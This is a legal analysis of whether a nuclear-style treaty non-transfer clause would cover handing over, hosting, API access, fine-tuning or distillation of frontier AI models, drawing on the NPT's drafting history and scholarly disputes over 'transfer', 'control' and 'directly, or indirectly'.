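# What counts as "transfer" of a frontier AI model under a treaty non-transfer clause

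## The clause, the model and seven cases to decide

A non-transfer clause is a commitment in a treaty not to pass a named item, or control over it, to others. The best-known example is the first article of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "directly, or indirectly". A treaty on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could borrow this wording.

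The negotiators of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had warheads in mind, and a state that gives away a warhead has one fewer. An AI model is a computer file plus the machines that run it. Its developer can send a copy of the file abroad and keep the original, or sell access to the model without sending the file. A rival can also train an imitation on the model's outputs. Someone would have to decide which of these counts as a transfer. Depending on how broadly they define it, the clause would stop anything from a few rare deals to most of the foreign trade in AI services.

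### What Articles I and II forbid

Article I, quoted here from the *Text of the Treaty* published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), says that a nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them. Nor may it "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a state without nuclear weapons to make or otherwise acquire them, or to gain control over them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons in turn may not receive the weapons or control over them, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek or receive help in making them.

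These prohibitions differ in reach. The ban on transfer covers "any recipient whatsoever", including allies, private groups and other nuclear-weapon states, while the ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons. The ban on transferring weapons or control applies whether the transfer is made "directly, or indirectly", and the ban on assistance applies to help given "in any way". An act that falls short of a transfer may therefore still breach Article I if it helps a state without nuclear weapons to make one. An AI treaty that copied only the transfer wording would not cover such help.

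The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, but it does not define "transfer", "control" or "nuclear weapon". Articles I and II forbid trade in the weapon, while other articles of the NPT encourage trade in the civilian technology around it. Article III lets states supply nuclear material and specialised equipment for peaceful purposes if the material is under international safeguards, and Article IV commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

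With models substituted for warheads, the borrowed clause would say roughly that no party may transfer a frontier model, or control over one, to anyone, directly or indirectly, and that no party may help a state outside the permitted group to build or acquire one. The NPT can ban the transfer of bombs while promoting power reactors because the two are different objects. But the same frontier model may both write a hospital's software and search for weaknesses in a power grid, so a ban on transferring it also blocks the civilian use. The permitted group would also need a new test, since AI has no obvious counterpart to the NPT's test of a nuclear explosion before a fixed date.

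### No AI treaty in force contains the clause

As of December 2026, no AI treaty in force appears to contain a non-transfer clause, and the drafts that private authors have published are not binding.

The nearest candidate is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2026), a European human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It deals with how governments and companies use AI, and none of its articles restricts passing models from one state to another. Article 25 encourages the parties to exchange information about AI. The text opened for signature also excludes national defence from its scope (Council of Europe, 2024). Its definition of an "artificial intelligence system" would not settle the meaning of transfer either,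 because a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs could equally be a file of weights in use or a remote service.

The convention is not in force either. Under Article 30 of the Council of Europe text, it takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026.

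The United States and China have got as far as talks. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that the two governments would open a dialogue by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), its agenda includes shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. These points cover testing, warning and military command, but not who may hold or use a model.

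### What there is to transfer

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the training data. The model's abilities depend on them. Together with the model's architecture (the plan for combining the numbers) and the code that runs it, the weights are enough to run a copy. They are also easy to move, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Custody of a model means physical or technical possession of a copy of its weights.

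Inference means running a trained model. The computer turns a user's request into numbers, combines them with the weights and produces an answer piece by piece. This does not change the weights, and the user need never see them. Inference takes a lot of specialised hardware, so a company can do little with the weights if it lacks suitable machines. But it needs neither the weights nor the machines to use a model that someone else runs.

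That is the usual commercial arrangement. A customer's software sends requests to the provider's servers through an API (application programming interface) and receives outputs. The provider keeps the weights, can record and limit what the customer does, and can close the account. It therefore keeps control, meaning the power to decide whether, how and by whom a model is used.

Hosted deployment means running a copy of the model on machines in another state or on a customer's premises. Either the provider or the customer may own those machines. If the customer owns them, the provider can encrypt the weights and rely on protected hardware that decrypts them only while the model runs. It is then hard to say who has custody, because the customer has the machines but cannot read the weights.

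Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Anyone with the weights can do it. A provider can also offer it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its servers, and the customer gets access to the altered model but not its weights.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A simple version needs only ordinary access to the teacher. The developer sends it a large number of requests and trains the student to answer in the same way. This does not involve copying the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, and may differ from the teacher in architecture and size, but it gains some of the teacher's ability. Nothing in the nuclear field closely resembles this.

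### How lawyers would read the clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 requires a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith and to give its terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the rest of the text, the preamble, any annexes, and agreements that the parties made when they concluded the treaty.

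Along with the context, the reader must take account of any later agreement between the parties on interpretation, any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement on its meaning, and other rules of international law that apply between them. If the parties intended a special meaning for a word, that meaning prevails.

Negotiating history comes last, because Article 32 treats drafts, statements and the circumstances of a treaty's making as supplementary means of interpretation. A reader may use them to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to settle the meaning where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. This history matters a great deal for the NPT, because *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025) found that the ordinary meaning of "transfer" supports more than one reading.

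No tribunal has had to decide how the Vienna Convention applies to an AI clause, but some consequences follow from the Convention's text. Articles 31 and 32 contain no rule that a borrowed phrase keeps its old meaning. An interpreter could consider the NPT as another rule of law between the same parties, or as part of the circumstances in which they concluded the AI treaty, especially if the negotiators openly copied it. Either way, the NPT's history would be evidence of what the new clause means but would not bind the interpreter.

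A treaty's purpose would matter more than usual in interpreting "transfer", because a new treaty has no past practice to go by. The word could therefore mean different things in treaties with different aims. If the preamble says the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, remote use of a model looks close to what the parties feared. If the stated aim is that a responsible government should always be able to switch a model off, remote use through a provider at home looks fairly harmless, but a copy abroad looks serious.

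A government could not escape the clause merely by classing an act as "no export" under its own law, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using domestic law to excuse its failure to perform a treaty. National export rules might count as practice showing the parties' agreement on what the clause means, but only if all the parties applied them in the same way.

### The seven cases

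In each case below, a developer in a state bound by the clause has a frontier model, and the other party is in a state that may not have one under the treaty.

- Case A: The developer sends the weights to a foreign company. The company can run, copy and retrain the model on its own machines without further permission.
- Case B: The developer runs the model in its own data centre abroad. A copy of the weights has crossed a border, but the developer's staff still operate the machines.
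- Case C: The developer installs a sealed copy on a foreign customer's machines. The customer can run the model but cannot read the weights.
- Case D: Foreign users query the model through an API. The weights stay on the provider's servers at home.
- Case E: A foreign customer fine-tunes the model on the provider's servers. The customer supplies the examples and uses the altered model, whose weights stay with the provider.
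- Case F: A foreign developer trains its own model on the outputs, with the provider's permission.
- Case G: A foreign developer does the same without permission, through accounts that disguise who is behind them.

The differences between the cases are deliberate. In both A and C, a copy is on a foreigner's machines, but only in A can the foreigner read it. In both B and C, the copy is abroad, but the machines have different owners. The customer in E can reshape the model's behaviour, while the user in D can only send it requests. F and G may involve the same requests, answers and student model. They differ only in whether the provider consents, so they test whether a transfer requires that consent.

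Each case also raises a question for both the provider's state and the receiving state. Article I of the NPT covers the giver, and Article II forbids a state without nuclear weapons to receive a transfer of them or "otherwise acquire" them. If an AI treaty copied both articles, the receiving state might breach it even when the provider's state had not.

The seven cases also assume that the treaty makes each state answerable for the developers on its territory. States make the undertakings in the NPT, but private firms own many of the leading AI models. The Council of Europe's convention needed a separate provision for private actors, under which each party declares how it will deal with them, and an AI non-transfer clause would probably need something similar. The cases leave out domestic recipients, although "any recipient whatsoever", read literally, would include a cloud company in the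 developer's own city.

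## What "transfer" and "control" mean in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The fullest arguments about what "transfer" and "control" mean in the NPT come from a dispute over nuclear sharing. The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. All five countries joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, so they may not receive nuclear weapons or control over them. American forces hold the bombs in peacetime, but in a war, allied pilots could carry them on allied aircraft. Russia began a similar arrangement with Belarus in 2023.

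Anna Hood, a law scholar at the University of Auckland, divides nuclear sharing into four practices: stationing weapons in a non-nuclear state, training its forces to use them, making nuclear policy jointly with it, and handing the weapons over in wartime. Hood applies the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation to each practice and gets a clear answer only for the wartime handover.

### Two senses of "transfer"

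Hood takes the ordinary meaning of "transfer" from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which gives several senses. These include to convey a thing from one person, place or situation to another, and to make over the possession or control of it.

Suppose the US Air Force flies a nuclear bomb to a base in Germany, where American personnel continue to guard it. If "transfer" means moving the bomb from one country to another, the United States has violated Article I and Germany has violated Article II. If it means handing over possession or control, neither state has violated the treaty, because Germany does not hold the bomb and cannot decide to use it.

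Training is harder to classify. An allied airman who handles a real bomb during an exercise arguably receives it from another person, which might count as transfer in the movement sense. Under the possession-or-control sense, Hood thinks the answer would depend on whether the trainees really possess the weapon and how much control they have over it. When West Germany asked about this problem in January 1967, American officials avoided it by replying that allies could own delivery vehicles and train on them, provided the vehicles carried no real warheads (Alberque 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*).

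*The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025) notes that the same dictionary also defines "transfer" as printing or copying something from one surface to another by contact. Colangelo, an American law professor who thinks nuclear sharing is lawful, mentions this only to show how many meanings the word has. But it shows that in ordinary English a person can transfer something and still have the original. That weakens one objection to applying the clause to AI, namely that a developer who sends a model's weights abroad has not transferred them because it still has its own copy.

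As Hood recognises, appealing to the treaty's purpose only moves the disagreement from the meaning of "transfer" to the meaning of "proliferation". If the aim is to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, it is odd to read "transfer" so that a state may spread them across five allied countries. The states that share weapons answer that proliferation happens only when control or ownership changes hands. Colangelo adds that an ally under American protection has less reason to build its own bomb, so stationing weapons there may even serve the treaty's purpose.

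### Why the clause mentions control separately

Article I forbids the transfer of weapons "or control over" them. Supporters of the movement sense can argue that if transferring a weapon already involved a change of control, the treaty would hardly need to ban the transfer of control as well. On this argument, a state must be able to transfer a weapon while keeping control of it, most obviously by moving it to another country.

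Hood replies that the separate mention of control is not redundant under the other reading. A state could send a weapon abroad and give up control along with it, or it could leave the weapon where it was and give up only control, for example by giving an ally the means to fire it. Negotiators who wanted to forbid both would have had good reason to mention control separately.

The strength of the reply depends on how "transfer" is defined. NATO states maintain that a transfer occurs only when a weapon is physically in another state and control over it has passed. On that definition, giving up control of a weapon that stays in its owner's territory is not a transfer of the weapon, so the separate mention of control prohibits something that would otherwise be allowed. The dictionary definition, however, requires a change of possession *or* control. On that wider definition, giving an ally control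 of a bomb in the United States would already be a transfer of the bomb, and the separate mention would add only emphasis. Hood accepts that it may have been meant for emphasis. It is therefore some evidence for the movement sense, but not strong evidence.

Whichever reading is right, a state can breach Article I without moving a weapon, because the text also forbids transferring control over one. For a frontier AI model, which people can use remotely, the ban on transferring control may matter more than the ban on transferring the object itself.

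### How much power amounts to control

"Control" is no clearer. Merriam-Webster defines the verb as exercising "restraining or directing influence over" something, or having power over it. Every NATO member except France sits in the Nuclear Planning Group, which develops the alliance's nuclear policy. A member that argues there against a deployment may have a restraining influence on the weapons, but it is one of many members, so it is difficult to say that it directs anything. It is also unclear whether a member has "power over" the weapons, because the definition does not specify whether the power must be complete or whether a share is enough. Hood finds that the ordinary meaning of "control" cannot settle the question.

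A host country's veto is a harder case than a seat on a committee. Writers on nuclear sharing usually describe a dual-key system in which the United States always keeps one key and the host has the other, so the host can refuse to let anyone launch the weapons from its territory even after Washington has decided to use them. Hayashi (2021) cautions in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited in Light of the NPT and the TPNW* that the real arrangements are secret and that this description is an assumption.

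Hayashi, a professor of international law at Kobe University, follows earlier writers in treating this veto as an exercise of the host's sovereignty over its territory, not as joint control of the bombs. Colangelo objects that the power to stop a launch looks like some degree of control, and that sovereignty does not fully answer the point because states can sign away territorial rights by treaty. A veto also fits the dictionary definition of control, since it is plainly a restraining influence. Colangelo still concludes that the arrangements are lawful, but has to rely on what the negotiators understood by "control" rather than on its ordinary meaning.

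During the negotiations, each superpower proposed a more definite standard, but the final treaty contains neither. In a January 1966 letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, President Lyndon Johnson wrote that proliferation happens when a country without nuclear weapons develops its own nuclear capability, or gains the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without an "explicit concurrent decision" by a nuclear power. By that standard, an ally may share in decisions as long as Washington can still refuse. The Soviet draft treaty of September 1965 was far stricter. It would have denied non-nuclear states any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons, even in a minor way.

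### What the negotiators left on record

Alberque traces earlier drafts whose wording would have prevented much of the later argument. An American draft of August 1965 banned the transfer of weapons "into the national control" of a non-nuclear state, which would have written a control requirement into the text. Soviet proposals against the "emplacement" of weapons on allied territory would instead have ruled out stationing them there. In September 1966 a joint working group of the two governments agreed on a text that included neither wording. The Soviet side also dropped its proposed bans on "participation" and "access", and the United States gave up the multilateral force, a proposed NATO nuclear force that member states would have owned and commanded together.

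Hood, drawing on Daniel Khalessi's archival research, thinks the resulting vagueness was deliberate. The Americans wanted wording that Moscow could accept and that did not outlaw what NATO was already doing.

Washington then put its own reading on paper. In April 1967 it gave its NATO allies answers to four questions about the draft:

- The ban covered bombs and warheads, but not the aircraft and missiles that deliver them.
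- Allies could consult and plan together on nuclear defence, so long as no transfer of weapons or control resulted.
- Deploying American weapons on allied territory involved no transfer of weapons or of control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty would no longer apply.
- A future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members, but nobody could transfer weapons, including ownership of them, to a multilateral body.

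The answer on deployment makes sense only if moving a weapon does not by itself count as transferring it. By relying on the treaty to lapse in wartime, the United States implicitly conceded that handing a weapon to allied forces would otherwise be a transfer.

On 28 April 1967 the American negotiator William Foster gave these answers to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, who did not comment. Alberque found no mention of them in later Soviet statements during the negotiations. International law can treat such silence as consent where a state that disagreed would be expected to object, and Colangelo thinks it was consent here. On this view, the two main negotiating powers gave "transfer" and "control" a special meaning that did not cover NATO's arrangements, and interpreters must respect that meaning under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention.

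American officials were less sure at the time. *Questions Most Likely to be Asked*, a US briefing paper of March 1967, said that the Soviets understood the American interpretations but could not be expected to approve NATO's arrangements in public. A year later Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the defence secretary that unilateral interpretations could not be expected to bind the Soviet Union. According to *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), the Soviet Union still believed after the negotiations that nuclear sharing violated at least the spirit of the treaty, though it muted its criticism.

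Hood also argues that Moscow's agreement would not have been enough, because many states negotiated the NPT and preparatory material counts only if it shows an understanding that all of them shared. The United States gave its interpretation to its allies and, by one account, to "key delegations" at the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, the main negotiating forum. Hood and a research assistant found no sign in the committee's records that its full membership discussed the interpretation. Washington chose not to publish it until 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing the American position.

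Statements by other delegations are mixed evidence on whether the ban covers a nuclear power stationing its own weapons abroad while keeping control of them. In 1966 Poland wanted to ban even "physical" transfers that left ownership, possession and control unchanged. Czechoslovakia praised the agreed text in August 1967 for leaving no loopholes, which suggests that it read the ban broadly. But Mexico had observed in July 1966 that neither superpower's draft appeared to forbid such stationing. India complained in September 1967 that the agreed text made no attempt to deal with it, and Mauritius made a similar complaint in 1968.

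The statements by India and Mauritius deserve some weight because both states disliked the conclusion they reached. They suggest that the possession-or-control reading was not only American, but they do not show that every negotiating state shared it, which is the standard Hood applies.

### Practice since 1968, and the exception for war

Later practice can settle a treaty's meaning only if it is common and consistent enough to show that the parties agree. The NPT's members meet every five years to review it. In 1975 they declared by consensus that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II, at a time when both superpowers openly kept nuclear weapons in other countries. That looks like acceptance of stationing, but Yugoslavia stated for the record that the document did not reflect the views delegations had expressed and that it would have opposed the text in a vote.

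States disagreed openly at later meetings. Sri Lanka argued in 1985 that the "act of transfer itself" made stationing a breach of both articles. Venezuela said in 1990 that the articles did not explicitly prohibit stationing if the weapons remained under the jurisdiction and control of the state that owned them. In 2015 Russia called NATO's nuclear sharing a blatant violation, but in 2023 President Vladimir Putin cited NATO's example to defend his own deployment in Belarus. Hood concludes that neither the text, the negotiating history nor later practice can settle whether states may station weapons abroad in peacetime, train allied forces to use them or make nuclear policy jointly.

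Hood entirely rejects the American position on war. Nothing in the treaty suspends it when fighting starts. Article X lets a state withdraw, on three months' notice, if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, which implies that the treaty binds a state until it withdraws. The 1985 review conference agreed that the parties shared the objective of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". So a nuclear-weapon state that is still a party may not hand its weapons, or control over them, to a non-nuclear ally during a war.

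One part of the history complicates this conclusion. Alberque reports that American and Soviet negotiators agreed in September 1966 that the treaty would not deal with control over nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". Hood could answer that an understanding between two governments does not bind everyone else, on this point or on stationing. In any case, that agreement concerns when the treaty applies and does not change the meaning of "control".

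### Hayashi's opposite conclusion

Hayashi concludes that NATO's peacetime arrangements are compatible with the treaty, and argues that the intentions behind "transfer" and "control" are clear from the drafting history. The superpowers compromised over NATO's weapons, and the non-aligned delegations knew about the dispute but left it to them. Hayashi thinks it unlikely that any signatory was wholly unaware of the arrangements. A state that learned more after signing could have declined to ratify, or perhaps pleaded error under the law of treaties. Hayashi also cites a February 1969 statement to the US Senate, made a year before the NPT took effect, that every UN member had been able to see the American answers and none had objected.

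Hood calls this conclusion questionable because of how Hayashi reached it. Hayashi's article does not examine the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms. It relies on secondary accounts of the negotiations, which concentrate on Washington and Moscow, and it considers later practice only from 1995, although the review conferences began in 1975. Hayashi appeals to ordinary meaning once, when discussing war. When an allied aircraft takes off with an American bomb, Hayashi writes, nobody can describe the bomb as still under sole American control without distorting the word. Hood and Hayashi therefore agree that the takeoff would transfer control. They disagree about whether the treaty would still be in force, because Hayashi thinks a general war could allow states to suspend or end it.

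On peacetime stationing, Hayashi and Hood disagree mainly about whether the parties had accepted a shared meaning in 1968. Hayashi believes they had, so later protests cannot displace it without a new agreement, but concedes that acceptance today is "less solid". Hood finds no such shared meaning. The evidence from the negotiations favors Hood, because silence from states that may not have seen the American answers is poor proof of what they intended. The 1969 statement helps Hayashi more, but it concerns what states tolerated after the text was final.

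Hayashi's answer depends on a bargain about particular weapons in particular countries, so an AI treaty could not simply adopt it. If negotiators copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's words without defining them, they would be closer to the situation Hood describes, with two reasonable meanings and no agreement on which applies.

### A movement test and a possession-or-control test

The two senses of "transfer" give two tests for whether an object has been transferred. An object meets the movement test if it has gone from one place or person to another, and the possession-or-control test if someone else now holds it or has power over its use. Hood, Hayashi and Colangelo apply these ideas to bombs, so what follows about models is an inference from the wording.

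For a frontier model, the movement test would depend on whether a copy of the weights has crossed a border or passed into another person's hands. One can happen without the other. A developer that copies a model to its own data centre abroad sends the weights across a border but still holds them. If it gives the weights to a foreign company's engineer who is visiting its home office, they change hands before crossing any border. A treaty would have to specify whether either event is enough to count as transfer, and also what item the clause covers. In its 1967 answers, the United States separated warheads from delivery vehicles, and the nearest equivalent would be to separate the weights from the chips and servers that run them.

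An advantage of the movement test is that it does not depend on fine judgements about power, but it could miss remote use. When a foreign user sends requests to a model that stays in its home country, only the requests and answers cross the border. Unless the treaty counted those answers as part of the model, there would be no transfer under this test, however useful the model was to the user.

Applying the possession-or-control test would mean establishing first who has custody of a copy of the weights that they can run, and then who decides whether the model runs, what it may do and who may use it. Under the dictionary's wording, a change in either custody or control would be a transfer. NATO's narrower definition would require both that the model be in the other state and that control had passed, so remote use would be covered by the separate ban on transferring control.

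API access would revive the old dispute over shared power. By Johnson's standard, a provider keeps control if it must approve each use or can at least stop it. The word "participate" in the Soviet draft would cover a customer with a much smaller say. An ordinary API customer chooses what to ask and what to do with the answer, within limits the provider sets. Whether that makes the customer a participant in control or just a user is as uncertain as the status of a NATO ally with a seat on a planning committee.

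Case A, the handover of weights to a foreign company, is a transfer under both tests. Case B, the developer's own data centre abroad, most closely resembles a nuclear bomb under American guard in Germany. The movement test would make Case B a transfer, but the possession-or-control test, on its face, would not.

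## What "directly, or indirectly" adds

The movement test and the possession-or-control test concern where an object ends up and who has power over it. Article I also covers how it gets there, since it forbids transfer "directly, or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters most when the weights never leave the developer. If selling access to a model or letting a rival train on its answers counts as transfer, the argument will probably be that the transfer is indirect.

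### How the phrase entered the treaty

The phrase predates the treaty negotiations. The State Department's *Draft Non-Transfer Declaration*, an undated text from the early 1960s, would have committed four nuclear powers not to transfer nuclear weapons "directly, or indirectly through a military alliance" into the national control of states without them. The American draft treaty of 17 August 1965 used almost the same words.

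In both texts, "indirectly" covered only transfer through an alliance. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations, writes in his three-volume study *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) that Washington defined the word so narrowly to leave room for NATO's planned multilateral nuclear force. Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* describes the first version of that plan, which would have given the alliance five American submarines with nuclear missiles that only the US president could release. The American draft allowed such a fleet because it would not have put weapons under any ally's national control.

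The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 was meant to stop the multilateral force. It banned any transfer made "directly or indirectly, through third States or groups of States" that would let a country or alliance without nuclear weapons own or control them. According to the State Department's short history of the negotiations, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Moscow sent a memorandum with the draft that named the force and a British alternative as the greatest danger of proliferation. A month later, the Soviet Union proposed a UN resolution, quoted by Alberque, that added military alliances to the list of routes.

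The words about third states mattered in these drafts because neither side's text yet prohibited one nuclear power from giving weapons to another. Without those words, the United States could have given a bomb to a nuclear power outside the treaty, which could then have passed it to West Germany.

In March 1966 the United States proposed an amendment that borrowed the Soviet formula and put it in a separate paragraph. A nuclear power could not take any of the prohibited actions, which included helping others to make weapons, "directly or indirectly through third States or associations of States". An undated American proposal, the National Security Archive's *Proposed Revised Articles of U.S. NP Treaty*, similarly bans various acts, including helping a state to gain physical access to nuclear weapons, and then bans doing any of them through third states. In these drafts, a state could assist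 either directly or indirectly, so "indirectly" did not mean "by assistance".

In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted a text that no longer mentioned third states, groups or alliances. The words "directly, or indirectly" now came at the end of the ban on transfer, and the ban on assistance had its own phrase, "in any way". Shaker notes that the treaty neither qualifies nor defines "directly, or indirectly".

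Negotiators may have deleted the list because it was too narrow, which would suggest that "indirectly" now covers more than third states. But they may also have deleted it because other words had made it unnecessary. The final text banned transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", so giving a weapon to an intermediary was itself a breach.

### What the negotiators said it meant

Heinrich Knappstein, the West German ambassador in Washington, noticed this overlap before the text was public. At a meeting with officials from the State Department and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) on 13 January 1967, he pointed out that the text already ruled out transfers to an alliance, so "indirectly" was not needed to stop them. The Soviet Union might therefore claim that the word had some other purpose, such as banning joint nuclear planning in NATO (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation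 between ACDA Director William C. Foster and West German Ambassador Heinrich Knappstein*, 1967).

The Americans explained "indirectly" in several ways. William Foster, the agency's director, said it was meant to give the Soviets more psychological reassurance, and that it referred back to the transfer of control. George Bunn, its general counsel, recalled that someone at the Geneva talks had imagined a state leaving a weapon in an unguarded house until somebody took it. Read literally, "transfer" might not cover this, and "indirectly" helped reassure people that the treaty did.

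Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the phrase ruled out transfer through a conduit or "by any special means", but that it "does not enlarge the scope of the term transfer". Foster and Meeker also said they had discussed three cases with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in October 1966: direct transfer to another state, indirect transfer through a conduit such as a state or alliance, and transfer to an association of states.

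This conversation has limited weight as evidence of what the treaty means, because it fails the test of shared understanding that Hood applies. The memorandum was secret, and the Americans were trying to reassure an ally who feared a broad reading.

But two later statements, which Shaker reports under the heading "Direct and Indirect Transfer", point in a similar direction. In November 1967 Switzerland told the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Geneva committee that it understood "indirect" to mean the supply of arms, explosives or technical assistance for military purposes through a third party, whether or not that party had joined the treaty. In 1969 Gerard Smith, then ACDA's director, told a US Senate committee that the words were there to prevent evasion by indirect means, as in many American laws. His example was passing a weapon through an intermediary that had not joined the treaty.

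Shaker reads "indirectly" together with "any recipient whatsoever" and concludes that it covers transfers through third states, individuals, companies and international organisations. This reading closes a gap, because only states can join the treaty.

The negotiators also discussed what form a transfer could take. In September 1967 the United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed adding "in any form whatsoever" to Article I. Its representative explained that a transfer could be a gift or a sale, could convey all or only some ownership rights, and could be permanent or temporary. The United States and the Soviet Union rejected the amendment as unnecessary because they thought Article I already ruled out proliferation in any form. Their reasoning, and the fact that they did not dispute Egypt's examples, suggest that lending a bomb would breach Article I just as selling one would.

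### Route, means and object

These statements support two different readings of "indirectly", and AI models make it necessary to consider a third.

- The route reading: "indirectly" covers passage through intermediaries. A state that sends a bomb to another state through an arms dealer has transferred it.
- The means reading: it covers any arrangement with the same result as delivery. Leaving a bomb where another state's agents will collect it is a transfer, even though nobody hands it over.
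- The object reading: it covers substitutes for the item or things derived from it. A state that supplies a complete bomb design has indirectly transferred a bomb.

Under the route and means readings, the recipient gets the item named in the treaty or control over it, whereas under the object reading the recipient may get something else that serves the same purpose.

All the official explanations support the route reading. Its weakness, as Knappstein noticed, is that it makes "indirectly" almost redundant once the treaty bans transfer to everyone. The means reading avoids this problem, and it fits Bunn's unguarded house and Meeker's "special means". It is also consistent with Smith's statement, which gave an intermediary only as an example of evasion. The Swiss definition slightly supports the object reading because it includes technical assistance, but it covers only assistance supplied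 by a third party.

The American answer on a future European federation limits the means reading. Foster told Knappstein that if the federation inherited British or French nuclear weapons, succession would be automatic and involve no act of transfer. West Germany could thus have become part of a nuclear-armed state without anyone breaching the treaty. That answer would be hard to defend if every arrangement that resulted in delivery counted as a transfer. A supporter of the means reading could say that the result would be different, since West Germany would no longer be a separate state and the number of nuclear powers would not rise.

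### Which words the adverbs modify

An adverb normally describes how an action is done, and the obvious verb in Article I is "transfer", so the article forbids transferring nuclear weapons indirectly. The object reading would instead require the adverb to describe the weapons, roughly as if the article banned the transfer of "indirect nuclear weapons". Applied to AI, the clause would forbid transferring a frontier model indirectly, but the adverb would not make an imitation of that model count as the model itself.

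A factory that ships every part of a machine in separate boxes has indirectly transferred the machine, and the customer can then assemble the machine named in the contract. Likewise, a state cannot escape the ban by sending a bomb in pieces. Someone defending the object reading might cite such cases to show that the thing sent can differ from the thing received, but they do not show that a different object counts as the bomb.

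The adverbs come immediately after "control over such weapons or explosive devices", so they could also describe the control. Article I would then forbid giving anyone indirect control over a weapon. Foster's remark that "indirectly" refers back to the transfer of control slightly supports this reading, although Foster may have meant only that a state could transfer control by an indirect route. The difference could matter a great deal in an AI treaty, because a customer who shapes a model's behaviour through the provider's settings arguably has indirect control over it.

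### The argument from the ban on assistance

If "indirectly" already covered helping another state build its own weapon, Article I's separate ban on assistance would be largely redundant. Lawyers generally prefer a reading that gives every part of a treaty some effect, so this counts against the object reading.

The preference is weaker than usual here because the treaty seems to contain overlapping terms elsewhere. On the route reading, "indirectly" adds very little to "any recipient whatsoever", and Foster described it mainly as reassurance. If the negotiators accepted that overlap, they may have accepted another.

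But a habit of repetition cannot explain why only the ban on transfer covers dealings with other nuclear powers. Shaker reports that the drafters deliberately left those powers out of the ban on assistance. This allowed the United States to continue helping Britain design, develop and make nuclear weapons, including by supplying technology, non-nuclear components and nuclear material. If such help counted as indirect transfer, Article I would forbid it, because the ban on transfer covers every recipient, including Britain. The object reading would therefore ban something that the treaty's main drafters meant to allow.

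A narrower version of the object reading avoids this problem by covering only finished substitutes and leaving out know-how, parts and materials. But under that version "indirectly" adds nothing in the nuclear case, since a finished bomb of a different design is still a nuclear weapon and the treaty already bans its transfer. The harder case is a recipient that builds the substitute itself. The NPT covers that case through its separate bans on manufacture and assistance. If an AI treaty left those bans out, judges and governments would be under pressure to stretch "indirectly" to cover it.

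Shaker points out that the ban on assistance does not expressly stop one non-nuclear state from helping another that has stayed outside the treaty. Egypt proposed an amendment to forbid this. The United States and the Soviet Union refused it, but said they would treat such help as a violation. Shaker, who served in the Egyptian delegation, still considers the omission a dangerous loophole. Reading "indirectly" broadly would not close it, because the ban on making transfers binds only nuclear-weapon states.

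It is also unclear how far the ban on assistance covers technology with many uses. At the January 1967 meeting, the West German diplomat Berndt von Staden said that "assist, encourage and induce" seemed to imply an intention. But he wondered whether the ban might also limit sales of computers, which could help a weapons programme whatever the seller intended. According to the State Department record, ACDA's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, replied that nuclear explosives should not be equated with the peaceful uses of atomic energy. His reply did not settle when an ordinary computer sale becomes assistance. Sales of general-purpose AI services would raise the same question far more often.

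### What the treaty's purpose supports

The best text for a broad reading is United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2028 of November 1965, which called for a treaty without loopholes that might allow states "to proliferate, directly or indirectly, nuclear weapons in any form". This strongly supports the means reading, because a weapon is just as dangerous if it arrives by an unusual arrangement. Supporters of the object reading can add that an effective substitute is as dangerous as the original.

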